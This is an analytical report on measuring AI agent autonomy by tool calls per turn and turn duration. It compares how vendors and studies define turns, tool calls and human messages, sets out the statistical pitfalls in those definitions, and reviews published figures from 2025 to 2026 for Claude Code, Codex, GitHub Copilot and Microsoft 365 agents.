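# Consecutive Tool Calls and Unsupervised Run Length as Measures of AI Agent Autonomy

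## What happens between two human messages

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to pursue a goal. After a person types an instruction, the agent searches files, runs commands or edits documents until it stops and returns a result or a question. It may take one action or several hundred before stopping, and may run for seconds or hours. Companies that sell agents log, and now publish, how many actions an agent takes per human message and how long it works before it stops. Readers often treat these figures as a measure of how much autonomy people give to AI.

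Most of the figures describe software work, and most come from the vendors' own logs. These vendors include Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the Claude Code coding agent, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models and the Codex coding agent.

### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or start a program itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." Instead, the model produces a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments, and another program must carry out the request. Each such request is a tool call.

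The harness is ordinary software, on a laptop or a server, that runs the tools, keeps the conversation history and enforces limits. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* describes it as software scaffolding that manages context, tools, prompts, state and control flow. Claude Code is a harness with a Claude model inside it.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle OpenAI built. The harness combines its standing instructions, a list of available tools, the conversation so far and the person's new message into a prompt, which it sends to the model in one model call. The model replies with either a message for the person or a request for one or more tool calls. If it requests tools, the harness runs them, adds the results to the history and sends the updated history back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call. Control then returns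 to the person, and everything since their message counts as one turn. The final reply can be a question rather than an answer.

The model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness resends the history each time and the prompt grows during the turn. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and fill the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can handle in one call. Codex avoids this by replacing the long history with a much shorter version before it reaches the limit.

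A human message starts this cycle, which then runs without human input until, normally, the model's own output ends it. By default, Anthropic's kit for running the Claude Code loop inside developers' own programs sets no limit on round trips or budget.

### One small request

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of that kit's documentation, describes an example turn that starts when a developer types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts" (auth.ts is a code file).

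| Model call | What the model requests | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the tests | Runs them and adds the output to the history: three failures |
| 2 | Read the code file and its test file | Adds the contents of both files |
| 3 | Edit the code file, then run the tests again | Changes the file, reruns the tests and adds the output: all three pass |
| 4 | No tool; a short text saying the bug is fixed | Shows the text and returns control to the developer |

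That makes four model calls, five tool calls and one turn. There are more tool calls than model calls because a model can request several tools in one reply. The harness can run harmless requests, such as reading two files, at the same time, but it runs edits and commands one after another.

Suppose the developer had typed only "fix the failing tests". The agent would first have to find the right files, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists a search for the relevant source files among the likely steps for that prompt. The search would bring the turn to six tool calls, though the developer would have given the agent hardly any more authority by leaving out a file name.

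Sources define "turn" differently. In the worked example, Anthropic's documentation uses it for a single round trip between model and tools, so by that count the request took four turns. Bolin uses it for the whole stretch from the person's message to the final reply. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), a university study of agent logs, calls the whole stretch a "request" and each model call, together with its tool calls, a "step". The whole stretch is the unit that bears on autonomy, because it begins with a human message and ends when the human has control again. Readers have to check which unit a "per turn" figure uses, since this small example has five tool calls per turn by Bolin's definition and a little over one by Anthropic's.

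If the developer replies with a second instruction, a second turn starts, and its history includes the first. A series of turns that share one history is a session. In Claude Code, a person can close a session and resume it later, which adds the new messages to the old history, or "fork" it, which copies the history into a new session and leaves the original unchanged. So a session can span days even if the agent worked for only a few minutes. Session length is therefore a poor measure of unsupervised work, and the published measures mostly use individual turns instead.

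### Who holds the logs

Counting tool calls or timing a turn requires a record of the turn, and several parties hold different parts of that record.

The fullest record of a turn is usually on the user's own computer. Claude Code writes every message, tool use and result to a plain-text file there, and Anthropic's *Data usage* gives the default storage period as 30 days. Codex also saves a log of each session. Zhu and colleagues found that both contain timestamped entries for the model and permission settings, the person's messages, the text the agent showed along the way, each tool call with its arguments, and each result. Only the model's reasoning is encrypted. The researchers used such files to collect about 4,300 sessions from the daily work of 43 developers, so outsiders can study whole turns without a vendor's help if users share their logs.

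An employer can keep a second record by having Claude Code send telemetry, which is usage data a product collects automatically, to the employer's own servers. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring usage*, an identifier links each prompt to every event that follows it until the next prompt, and optional tracing separates the time a tool call spent waiting for permission from the time it spent running. Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* explains that administrators of Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, can see whether a user approved each action, rejected it, or had already granted a permission that let it run automatically.

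How much a vendor can see depends on how the customer reaches the model. Anthropic wrote both the model and the harness for Claude Code. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, its February 2026 study of millions of interactions, explains that the company can link this product's requests together and follow a piece of work from start to finish. Anthropic's view is still incomplete, because users can switch off the operational metrics that Claude Code sends back, and those metrics are off by default for customers who reach Claude through cloud services such as Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex. These customers are probably companies more often than hobbyists.

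Many other customers build their own agents on Anthropic's programming interface (API) and supply their own harness. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the customer's software sends the whole conversation with every request and Anthropic's servers treat each request as new. The February study's researchers had no reliable way to join these requests into sessions, so they analysed API use one tool call at a time. They read the history in each request as context for judging that call, but the history stops at the moment of the call, the customer's software may have composed some of the messages in it, and any later human review happens on the customer's side, where the researchers could not see it.

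Published figures on tool calls per turn and turn duration therefore rely heavily on the vendors' own products, where whole turns are visible. Anthropic now also rents out a ready-made harness that it runs itself. According to its *Claude Managed Agents overview*, the company stores the full event history on its servers, so it also has complete sessions from customers who choose that service.

### Three measures

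The simplest measure is tool calls per turn, the number of tool calls an agent makes between two human messages. For the request about auth.ts, the agent makes five.

The second quantity that vendors publish is the time between human inputs, usually reported as turn duration. In the February study, the clock starts when Claude starts working and stops when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Time spent waiting for the user's next message is not counted. Turn duration can change a lot while the number of tool calls stays the same. If each run of the tests for auth.ts takes ten minutes instead of ten seconds, the turn grows by nearly twenty minutes but still contains five tool calls. A faster model shortens the turn without changing the count. Partly for this reason, the study's researchers call turn duration an imperfect proxy for autonomy.

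The remaining measure is the running time of background agents, which a person starts and leaves alone or a schedule starts with no person present. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* separates scheduled work from "turn-based" loops, where a prompt starts the work and the agent stops when the task looks complete or it needs more information. A job that starts at three every morning may have no human message before or after it, so the interval between two human messages is not clearly defined and only the running time can be reported.

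### No input, and nobody watching

The February study defines autonomy, somewhat informally by its researchers' own account, as how far an agent works without people directing or overseeing it. At the low end, the agent does exactly what someone asked for, and at the high end, it chooses what to do and how, with little or no human involvement. The researchers add that autonomy emerges in a deployment from the combination of the model's behaviour, the user's way of supervising and the product's design, rather than being a fixed property of the model.

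Under Claude Code's manual setting, the harness asks the developer before each file edit and shell command, so the auth.ts request brings three interruptions, one for the edit and two for the test runs. At the time of the February study, the product asked for approval by default. Current versions default to an automatic setting in the terminal, in which a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks risky ones without asking, so the developer may see no interruptions at all. Both settings involve five tool calls and could use the same model, but they differ in what the agent may do on its own.

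The definition refers to both human direction and human oversight, but the logs record direction much better. Messages, approvals and interruptions are logged, while a person who watches the screen, finds nothing wrong and says nothing leaves almost no record. Claude Code's telemetry includes a counter of active time, which covers the user's typing and reading as well as the agent's work. But the counter lacks the identifier that links events to a prompt, so it does not show which turn the user was reading.

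Many developers watch the agent as it works. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) observed 19 Microsoft developers using the agent in the code editor Cursor on real problems. The researchers classified the developers' actions using a list adapted from earlier work on code completion, and they had to add an action for following the agent's work as it ran. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026, and 57% reported that they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed.

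People don't always watch the whole run. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of how developers supervise coding agents, developers left routine coordination to the agents during the work and stepped in when needed. A log that contains only messages and tool calls doesn't show whether a person spent an uninterrupted half hour following every step, waiting to be called or out of the room. Some supervision also happens outside the run. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) started supervising when they configured the agent and planned the task, and continued when they checked the result.

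Tool-call counts can also overstate oversight, because a human input does not prove that the person was paying attention. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of respondents often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Telemetry would record each of those approvals as a human decision. In the February study, Anthropic's researchers say that oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters" and does not require approving every action. That is a reasonable standard, but a count of tool calls cannot show whether anyone meets it.

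Besides human attention, autonomy involves delegated authority, meaning the decisions an agent may make, and the consequences it may cause, without asking. People care about autonomy largely because of what an agent could do with it. The five tool calls on auth.ts touch files on one computer, and Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the developer can undo the change. A command that releases the same code to customers is one tool call, but the saved copies do not cover remote systems. Counting tool calls would still rate the first turn as five times as autonomous as the second. The published figures do not by themselves settle what anyone may infer from such counts about delegated authority, or under what conditions.

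## What counts as a tool call, a turn and a human message

Tool calls per turn is a count for a single request, but for a whole product it is the total number of tool calls divided by the total number of turns. Whoever calculates it has to decide which actions to count, which messages came from a person, and how to reduce millions of turns to one figure. Those decisions can change the result severalfold even when the agents' behavior stays the same.

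OpenTelemetry, an open standard for the records that programs emit about their own operation, partly standardizes how agent activity is recorded. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, still in "Development" status, sets names for model calls, tool calls and whole agent runs. A companion page, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, defines the model-call record as a call that generates a response or requests a tool call, which fits the agent loop well. But none of the eight predefined operations represents a human message, so an analyst has to infer where a turn begins from a conversation identifier and a history in which some messages carry the role "user".

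Products and studies fill this gap with their own definitions. VS Code's *Monitor agent usage with OpenTelemetry* describes the records that Microsoft's code editor keeps for GitHub Copilot, a coding agent. They include a "turn count", the number of round trips to the model, as in Anthropic's worked example. *CacheWise* (2026), a study of how servers handle coding agents, also counts each new model request as a turn. Coding agents make roughly one tool call per model call, so by this definition almost any agent makes about one tool call per turn.

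### Calls that merge or split the work

Suppose a developer asks to have a function renamed in the twelve files where it appears. One agent edits each file separately, making twelve tool calls. Another writes a short script that changes all twelve and runs it with one call. Both agents change the same lines with the same authority, but their tool call counts differ by a factor of twelve.

A single shell call can list a folder or rebuild a project, and shell calls are common. *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of 28.5 million tool calls by cloud agents on GitHub, classifies 37.4% of the calls as shell interaction. *TraceBench* (2026), a test of how well agents find causes in time-series data, addresses this by separately counting model calls, well-formed tool calls, runs of Python inside those calls, and statements in the Python code.

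The number of tool calls can also overstate how much work an agent did. In the logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, one of Codex's three most used tools sends input to a command that is already running, so one long command can account for several calls. Also, 14.2% of the calls in *AgentLogs* concern setup and progress and do little of the work the person asked for.

According to Anthropic's telemetry documentation, Claude Code logs a tool result only if the tool ran, and a refused call appears only in a separate record of permission decisions. An analyst who counts tool results therefore leaves out every call that a person or a classifier blocked, and those are the calls where supervision had the most visible effect.

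Coding agents don't often request several tool calls in one reply. Zhu and colleagues found an average of 1.2 tool calls per model call, with a median of one and a 99th percentile of four. The average varies by product, and their totals work out at 1.01 for Claude Code and 1.34 for Codex. It seems to vary with the model too. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed Claude Code sessions that ran mainly on ByteDance's Doubao models instead of Claude. Its averages imply about 2.2 tool calls per reply, if "agent turn" in its table means one reply, as the paper's use of the term elsewhere suggests.

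Some studies put model calls in the numerator instead, usually because their researchers care about server load. For coding agents, the two counts are close on average. Zhu and colleagues report 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls per turn. The counts differ in individual turns because parallel requests add tool calls and the closing reply adds a model call with no tool call. The harness also makes its own model calls, which *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists among the overheads of running an agent. Claude Code's telemetry labels each model call by origin, such as context compaction. A count that ignores these labels would include every call the harness makes to summarize the context and every call from a subagent.

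### Messages that no person wrote

The denominator is harder to get right because not every message with the role "user" comes from a person. Harnesses also send their own text under that role, including system reminders, instructions for particular skills, and heartbeats, which are messages sent on a schedule. Min and colleagues checked who wrote the "user" messages in 252,557 sessions from Claude Code and OpenClaw, an agent that people use mainly for communication, scheduling and other everyday tasks. Users had written 74.8% of these messages in Claude Code and only 30.8% in OpenClaw.

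The last two rows below divide the averages that Min and colleagues published.

| Average per session | Claude Code | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 52.4 | 22.2 |
| Input turns | 7.8 | 10.7 |
| Input turns written by users | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| Tool calls per input turn | 6.7 | 2.1 |
| Tool calls per input turn written by a user | 9.0 | 6.7 |

Claude Code appears to do more than three times as much per message as OpenClaw when every "user" message is counted. The gap shrinks to about a third when only messages written by people are counted. The comparison therefore depends more on how messages are labelled than on what the agents did.

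The bottom row also has a problem. A heartbeat can start an agent working, so dropping heartbeats from the denominator while keeping their tool calls in the numerator credits people with work that a timer started. It is better to assign each tool call to the message that triggered it and to report separately the runs that no person started.

Claude Code's own telemetry has the same problem. It logs a "user_prompt" event for each submitted prompt, including, according to its documentation, "turns Claude Code starts on its own". The event also covers typed commands, such as the one that compacts the history, which come from a person but assign no task. A company that counts these events to measure how often its staff instruct the agent will overestimate that number and so underestimate tool calls per human message.

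### People who step in without starting a turn

The denominator can also omit some human input, most plainly approvals. The auth.ts request makes five tool calls, but it needs three approvals under Claude Code's manual setting, so at most three of those calls (the first test run and the two file reads) happen between one human input and the next. Both five and three are correct counts, but three is closer to what most people would mean by unsupervised work.

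Whether an agent's question ends a turn can depend on how the agent asks it. *SWE-chat* (2026), a dataset of real people's sessions with coding agents, treats a turn as complete only when the agent responds. If the agent ends its reply with a question in ordinary text, the turn is over and the answer starts a new one. If it asks the same question through Claude Code's question tool, the turn stays open. An update that made agents prefer the tool would therefore lengthen the measured turns, even if people answered as many questions as before.

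Developers sometimes type a correction while the agent is still working. Zhu and colleagues count a model call as user-initiated only if its new input begins with a user message. The harness delivers a mid-run message together with the next tool result, so their rule classes the resulting call as tool-initiated. A message that never leads to another model call is not counted at all. In their data the effect looks small, with 8.9 user-initiated model calls per session against 9.2 user requests. It could be much larger among people who steer constantly, whose agents are the most closely supervised.

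Agents that work away from the developer's screen need separate rules for counting human messages. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) examines Copilot's cloud agent, which takes on an issue, opens a pull request (a proposed change to the code) and works there by itself. The study counts a comment as a human intervention only if it tags the agent with "@copilot". This rule is workable, but it excludes a reviewer's comment telling a colleague in the same thread that the change is wrong. GitHub's *Copilot usage metrics API adds agent app activity* (2026) uses a coarser unit for agents from other companies. It defines a "user-initiated interaction" as the start of a job, so follow-up instructions during the job are not counted.

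### Mean, median and maximum

Even when the rules for counting tool calls and turns are settled, "tool calls per turn" can refer to different statistics. If three turns contain 2, 0 and 30 tool calls, the mean is 10.7, the median is 2 and the maximum is 30. A vendor could truthfully publish any of these as "tool calls per turn".

Real data are skewed in the same way. For tool calls per turn, Zhu and colleagues found a mean of 10.8, a median of 2 and a 90th percentile of 30. A minority of long runs raises the mean to a value that few turns come close to, so the median better describes an ordinary request. Both figures also depend on whose sessions are in the sample. TraceLab's *How much work does one coding session, and one request, contain?* repeats the calculation on a later, larger pool from the same project and reports a mean of 8.9 and a median of 1. Agents may have changed between the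 two samples, but the set of contributed sessions also changed.

Averages per turn depend on whether turns without tool calls are counted. If an analyst drops the empty turn from the example because the agent did no work in it, the mean and the median both become 16. At least a quarter of the turns that Zhu and colleagues collected had no tool calls. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, a study of one week of GitHub Copilot telemetry from June 2026, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) put 20.2% of turns in a group of turns that typically involve a single model call and no tools. A figure "per agentic turn" leaves such turns out, so it is not comparable with a figure for all turns.

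The order of averaging also affects the result. If one session has a single turn of 30 calls and another has ten turns of 2 calls each, dividing the 50 calls by the 11 turns gives about 4.5 calls per turn. Averaging within each session first, then across the two sessions, gives 16, because the 30-call turn then has as much weight as the ten short turns together.

Averaging the longest run in each session is probably the most misleading way to measure how far people let agents go. A session with more turns has more chances to contain a long run, so the average grows with session length even if nothing about the agent or the person changes.

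A simple model shows how strongly session length affects the maximum number of tool calls per turn. If nine in ten turns take 2 tool calls and one in ten takes 30, at random, the expected mean is 4.8 calls per turn for any session length. A session of n turns has a 1 − 0.9ⁿ chance of including at least one 30-call turn, so the expected maximum is 2 + 28 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ).

| Turns in the session | Mean calls per turn | Expected maximum |
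|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 13.5 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 20.2 |
| 50 | 4.8 | 29.9 |

Going from five turns to ten raises the expected maximum by half. Session length differs greatly between people and can change with the software. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the median session had one request and the 99th percentile had 137. Better context compaction, or an easier way to resume an earlier conversation, would lengthen sessions and raise the average maximum. To use this statistic as evidence of growing autonomy, a vendor would have to compare sessions with the same number of turns.

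### What "87% autonomous" means

A second popular figure is the share of model calls that the agent, rather than the user, initiated. Liu and colleagues report 87% for GitHub Copilot and list it under "Autonomy level" in a comparison with chatbots. This share is calls per turn in another form, though it reads like a separate finding.

If a turn has m model calls, the user's message triggers the first and tool results trigger the other m − 1. The agent-initiated share is therefore (m − 1)/m. The auth.ts request has four model calls, so its share is 75%.

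The identity also holds for a dataset whose turns differ in length. If T turns contain M model calls, then T calls are user-initiated and the share that are not is (M − T)/M = 1 − T/M. Since M/T is the mean number of model calls per turn, the share is 1 − 1/m, with m now the mean. The identity requires only that each turn have exactly one user-initiated call, which is how Liu and colleagues define a turn.

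*Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) publishes both figures for two Microsoft 365 products. Its totals are 760.5 million model calls and 95.1 million turns, or 8.0 calls per turn, which gives 87.5%, almost exactly the 87% it reports. However, the text pairs that 87% with a mean of 6.6 calls per turn, which would give only 84.8%. The per-turn averages may come from a smaller sample than the totals.

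| Product | Model calls per turn | 1 − 1/m | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Deep Research | 9.38 | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| Microsoft Enterprise Chat | 2.49 | 59.8% | 59.9% |
| GitHub Copilot, from totals | 8.0 | 87.5% | 87% |

Other ratios can also be converted to shares. *CacheWise* reports that tool-triggered requests are 20 times as frequent as user-initiated ones at the median, which is a share of 95%. *Codified Context* (2026), a case study of 283 coding sessions, counts 2,801 human prompts and 16,522 "autonomous agent turns". That is 5.9 agent turns per prompt, or an agent share of 85.5%.

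The conversion gives the wrong result when someone uses the wrong average. If the turns with 2, 0 and 30 tool calls make one tool call per model reply, they have 3, 1 and 31 model calls. Of these 35 model calls, 32 are agent-initiated, or 91%. Averaging the three turns' own shares gives 54%, and putting the median turn of three model calls into the formula gives 67%. The 91% mostly reflects the one long turn, which has 31 of the 35 model calls.

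The percentage form also distorts comparisons, because it rises steeply at first and then flattens. Going from one model call per turn to two raises the share from 0 to 50%, while going from 8 to 16, a far larger change in how long an agent runs, raises it only from 87.5% to 93.8%. Microsoft's Enterprise Chat reaches 60% with about two and a half calls per turn, although Arya and colleagues chose it as their low-agency reference product. Almost any assistant that looks something up before answering counts as "mostly autonomous" by this measure.

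"Agent-initiated" here means only that a model call followed a tool result instead of a human message, so the auth.ts request scores 75% whether or not the developer approves each step.

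## Reported tool calls per turn, 2024 to 2026

None of the main published datasets counts tool calls per turn in 2024. The earliest starts in February 2025, so these datasets can't show whether agents now run longer between messages than they did in 2024. The closest substitute is an August 2025 survey of 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers, who estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier. Anthropic warns that such recollections can be distorted. Even accurate estimates would show only how often people used Claude, not how many actions it took per message.

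### The longest streak in each transcript

The survey is part of *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), which also contains the most direct evidence that runs have grown longer. Anthropic analysed 200,000 transcripts of its own staff's Claude Code sessions from February and August 2025. The longest run of consecutive tool calls in each transcript averaged 9.8 in February and 21.2 in August, an increase of 116%, while the average number of human turns per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1.

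According to the study's summary, Claude Code used to complete about 10 actions before needing human input and now completes around 20. These figures describe the longest streak in a session, but the summary presents them as typical. A transcript's average turn can't be longer than its longest, so the staff's average turn, averaged within each transcript and then across transcripts, had at most 21.2 tool calls and probably far fewer.

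The average longest streak tends to rise with the number of turns per session, but sessions here had fewer human turns than before. In the earlier model with occasional 30-call turns, the expected maximum is 15.1 calls for a six-turn session and 11.6 for a four-turn session. The drop in human turns should therefore have shortened the average longest streak by nearly a quarter. The average more than doubled instead, so the rise was not caused by more turns per session.

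The drop in human turns is harder to interpret. Anthropic's researchers suggest that a given task now needs less human input, but the tasks in August differed from those in February. Developers who learn to combine several instructions in one message also produce fewer turns and longer streaks.

### What an ordinary turn contains

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers a much wider population, with about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Each prompt led to about 10 actions on average and sometimes more than 100. A typical session had about four turns. The sample excludes non-interactive use, which the researchers call a substantial share of activity.

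The staff's 21.2 in August 2025 is based on the longest streak of consecutive tool calls per transcript, while the average of 10 is per prompt. The figures also describe different people, so the difference between them does not by itself show that autonomy fell.

Anthropic's average of 10 tool calls per turn is close to the mean of 10.8 in the logs that Zhu and colleagues collected from 43 developers. The median in those logs was only 2, and the 99th percentile was 113. The logs come from the researchers' own daily work between September 2025 and June 2026, so they mostly show how people in a university research setting use Claude Code and Codex.

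The GitHub Copilot dataset is far larger and less skewed. Liu and colleagues used telemetry from Copilot's agent in two Microsoft code editors, Visual Studio and VS Code, during the first week of June 2026. The sample covers 13.5 million sessions, 95.1 million turns and 3.2 million users, all from data-centre regions in the United States. It includes timings, tool names and token counts, but no prompts or code. The median turn had 4 tool calls, the mean was 7.6 and the 90th percentile was 21. Copilot's median is higher than that of the 43 developers' agents but its mean is lower, so which runs longer depends on whether medians or means are compared.

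The Copilot paper reports a median of 4.5 calls per turn and a mean of 6.6. Its comparison with chatbots lists a median of 15 calls "per interaction" and a mean of more than 40. These are easy to mistake for per-turn figures, but they count the model calls in a whole session.

The paper's totals and stated averages differ for tool calls, as they do for model calls. The totals give 8.1 tool calls per turn and 57 per session, while the stated averages are 7.6 and 43.6. The researchers explain that they analysed a subset of the traces except when computing aggregate metrics. That subset probably contained fewer heavy sessions, which makes the totals the better guide to the mean.

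*SWE-chat* draws on a different group, developers who install a logging tool from the company Entire. The tool lets them attach their agent sessions to their public code, which *SWE-chat* collects from GitHub. By September 2026 the dataset held almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users, with more than 229,000 prompts and 1,996,558 tool calls, or about 8.7 calls per prompt. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own code repository. Sessions whose output the developer threw away are often missing, because a log reaches the dataset only alongside a commit (a saved change to the code). The prompt count appears to include some messages that the harness wrote, since the researchers had to remove such messages before sorting prompts by topic. Any such messages in the count lower the number of calls per prompt.

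### Longer runs for expert users

Anthropic's June 2026 study also tested whether the number of tool calls per turn depends on the user's expertise. A Claude model read each transcript and rated the user's apparent expertise at the task on a five-point scale, based on how precise the user's directions were, what the user asked Claude to verify, and who tended to correct whom. The rating is specific to the task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner.

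Each prompt led to about 5 actions and 600 words of output in a typical novice session, compared with about 12 actions and 3,200 words in a typical expert session. The gap appeared within every kind of work and every band of estimated task value.

Much of the gap is associated with other differences between the sessions. When the researchers controlled for kind of work, task value, month, occupation and model family together, each step up the expertise scale added only 9% to the number of actions. The four steps from novice to expert would therefore multiply the count by 1.09⁴, or about 1.41, raising a novice's 5 actions to about 7 instead of 12.

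The rating of user skill comes from the same transcript as the actions, so a model that reads a long, successful run may credit the user with more skill than it would after reading a short one. The researchers acknowledge that their classifiers are hard to validate at scale.

If the gradient is real, it complicates the use of tool calls as a measure of autonomy. The people with the longest runs also gave the most precise directions and asked for the most relevant checks. Their agents did more per message partly because the message contained more guidance. (The count also varies with who makes the decisions, from about 8 actions per turn when the user keeps control of execution to about 16 when Claude controls the planning.)

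### Agents that search instead of code

Outside software work, the best per-turn counts come from Microsoft 365. Arya and colleagues analysed four of its products between late June and early August 2026, two of which recorded turns in a usable way. Deep Research, which answers a question through many searches of a company's information, made 17.0 million model calls in 691,293 sessions over eight days. Enterprise Chat made 104.0 million model calls in 13.2 million sessions in one day.

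Deep Research averaged 9.38 model calls per turn and Enterprise Chat averaged 2.49. The study gives no ratio of tool calls to model calls for either product, so these means can't be converted exactly into tool calls. The first model call in each turn responds to the person, so Deep Research made about 8.4 further model calls per turn on its own and Enterprise Chat made about 1.5.

Copilot's totals work out to an average of 7.0 further calls per turn. A ranking by calls per turn would put Deep Research ahead of Copilot, even though Copilot's agent can edit a developer's files and run commands, while Deep Research mainly searches and reads.

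The suite's coding agent can't be included in the comparison because its logs record tool executions and other events instead of model calls and have no turn counter. The researchers could report only a median of 10 tool calls per session.

| Users and product | Period | What the figure counts | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff, Claude Code | February 2025 | Longest streak of tool calls per transcript | 9.8 | – |
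| Anthropic staff, Claude Code | August 2025 | Longest streak of tool calls per transcript | 21.2 | – |
| Claude Code users generally | October 2025 to April 2026 | Actions per prompt | about 10 | – |
| 43 developers, Claude Code and Codex | September 2025 to June 2026 | Tool calls per turn | 10.8 | 2 |
| Open-source developers, several agents | January to September 2026 | Tool calls per prompt | 8.7 | – |
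| GitHub Copilot users | June 2026 | Tool calls per turn | 7.6 | 4 |
| Microsoft 365 Deep Research users | June 2026 | Model calls per turn | 9.38 | – |
| Microsoft 365 Enterprise Chat users | July 2026 | Model calls per turn | 2.49 | – |

Leaving aside the staff's longest streaks, the coding averages range from roughly 8 to 11 tool calls per human message. The two published medians are 2 and 4.

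### Which counts rose

Most of these figures combine weeks or months of data into one number, so they cannot show a trend. Besides the staff study, two projects have published the same ratio more than once, and their results differ on the direction of change.

The first release of *SWE-chat*, in April 2026, had 355,000 tool calls over 63,000 prompts, or 5.6 calls per prompt. By the September release the ratio had risen 55%, to 8.7. If that release kept all the earlier data, the sessions added since April average about 9.9 calls per prompt.

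However, the contributors also changed. The number of code repositories grew from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%. The TraceLab ratio fell from 10.8 to 8.9 between its two samples, which also differed in their contributed sessions.

Vendors also publish measures of total output, which readers can mistake for evidence of longer runs. Cursor reports that AI edits per developer nearly tripled from the first week of January, and that the median pull request more than doubled in size. Longer turns could produce both results, but edits would also triple if a developer sent three times as many prompts, or kept three agents busy at once, with turns no longer than before. In Cursor's most engaged group of users, 86.6% had started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of users between the median and the 90th percentile.

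The staff study is the strongest support for a rising trend because it covered one product and one employer and used the same statistic at both dates. The longest runs of that company's employees roughly doubled in six months of 2025, although the number of turns per transcript fell.

### Rival explanations for the rise

Anthropic's researchers interpret the change as people delegating more autonomy to Claude. Harder tasks, more skilled users, better models, and tools that split work into smaller pieces could each also have lengthened the streaks of tool calls. The published numbers allow a rough test of some of these explanations.

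Between February and August, the share of transcripts that involved building new features rose from 14.3% to 36.9%, and the share that involved design or planning rose from 1.0% to 9.9%. If this change in tasks alone explained the rise in the average longest streak from 9.8 to 21.2 calls, feature and planning transcripts would have needed an average longest streak of about 40 calls in both months, and all other transcripts about 4.

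It is implausible that the longest streaks in feature and planning work are ten times as long as those in other work. In the Copilot data, the type of user with the longest loops had a median of 20 tool calls per turn, about four times as many as the largest group, who mostly read and search code. If feature and planning work doubled the longest streak, the shift in the mix of work would have raised the average from 9.8 to about 12.5, roughly a quarter of the observed increase. The true shift in the mix may be smaller, because a transcript could have more than one label.

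Tasks could also have become harder within each category. The researchers estimated each transcript's complexity on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average rose from 3.2 to 3.8. A typical task at the lower score was troubleshooting Python import errors, and a typical task at the higher score was building and optimizing a caching system. Harder tasks plausibly take more actions, but nobody has published how many extra calls each point on this scale adds. The score is also estimated from the transcript, so a large number of tool calls may itself make a task look more complex.

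The expertise gradient limits how much of the increase more skilled users could explain. At 9% per level, turning every novice into an expert, a rise of four levels, would increase the number of actions by 41%, far short of 116%. This comparison is rough because the gradient concerns ordinary prompts from the general public, while the 116% concerns the longest streaks of Anthropic's staff.

Expertise at a task is also different from experience with an agent. In interviews for the staff study, many employees said they started with simple questions and handed over more complex work as their trust grew. The expertise scale does not measure that kind of learning, and much of it can happen in six months.

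Products divide the same work into different numbers of tool calls. Zhu and colleagues collected logs from 43 developers and published tool calls for each product, but turns only for Claude Code and Codex combined. Their counts of user-initiated model calls allow an estimate of about 19,600 turns in Claude Code and 18,600 in Codex, or about 7 and 16 tool calls per turn. The two groups of users overlap, since 16 of the developers used both products. Some of the difference could come from the kinds of tasks people gave each agent, and some from Codex's use of separate calls to deal with a command that is already running.

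A change in the mix of products can therefore raise an average on its own. If every agent other than Claude Code in *SWE-chat* behaved like Codex in these logs, the fall in Claude Code's share from 85% to 69% would have raised calls per prompt by about 16%, much less than the actual 55% increase.

New bookkeeping tools do not account for the gap either. Task-list updates, searches for available tools and calls that manage subagents make up 6.7% of the September total, and removing them would lower the ratio only from 8.7 to 8.1. The logs also include subagent transcripts where the product supports them, and a change between releases in how fully the dataset captured those transcripts could matter more.

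The staff study covered only Claude Code, which rules out a shift between products, but Claude Code itself could have changed between February and August. The study doesn't break streaks down by tool, so outsiders can't check whether the August version needed more calls for the same edit.

By August, Anthropic's most capable models were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Better models do not necessarily make more consecutive tool calls. A stronger model can lengthen a streak by continuing where a weaker one would have stopped with a wrong answer or a question. It can also shorten a streak by finding the right file at the first attempt and avoiding failed commands. Turns with repeated tool failures are among the longest in the Copilot data, so an agent that fails less often could become more useful while its average number of calls falls.

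The average can easily change without any improvement in the agents. In the week of Copilot data, turns contained more model calls and tool calls at the weekend than on weekdays, and the users with the longest loops were more active then. The agents were no better at the weekend, so the most likely reason is that different people were working, or that they had time for bigger tasks.

Over a longer period, a change in who uses the product can have a large effect on average tool calls per turn. Weighting the median for each Copilot user type by its share of users gives an average of about 6.2. If the share of users who mostly read code fell by 10 percentage points and the share with the longest loops rose by the same amount, the average would rise by about a quarter, to about 7.7, with no change in how any type of user behaves.

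### Why two dates cannot separate the causes

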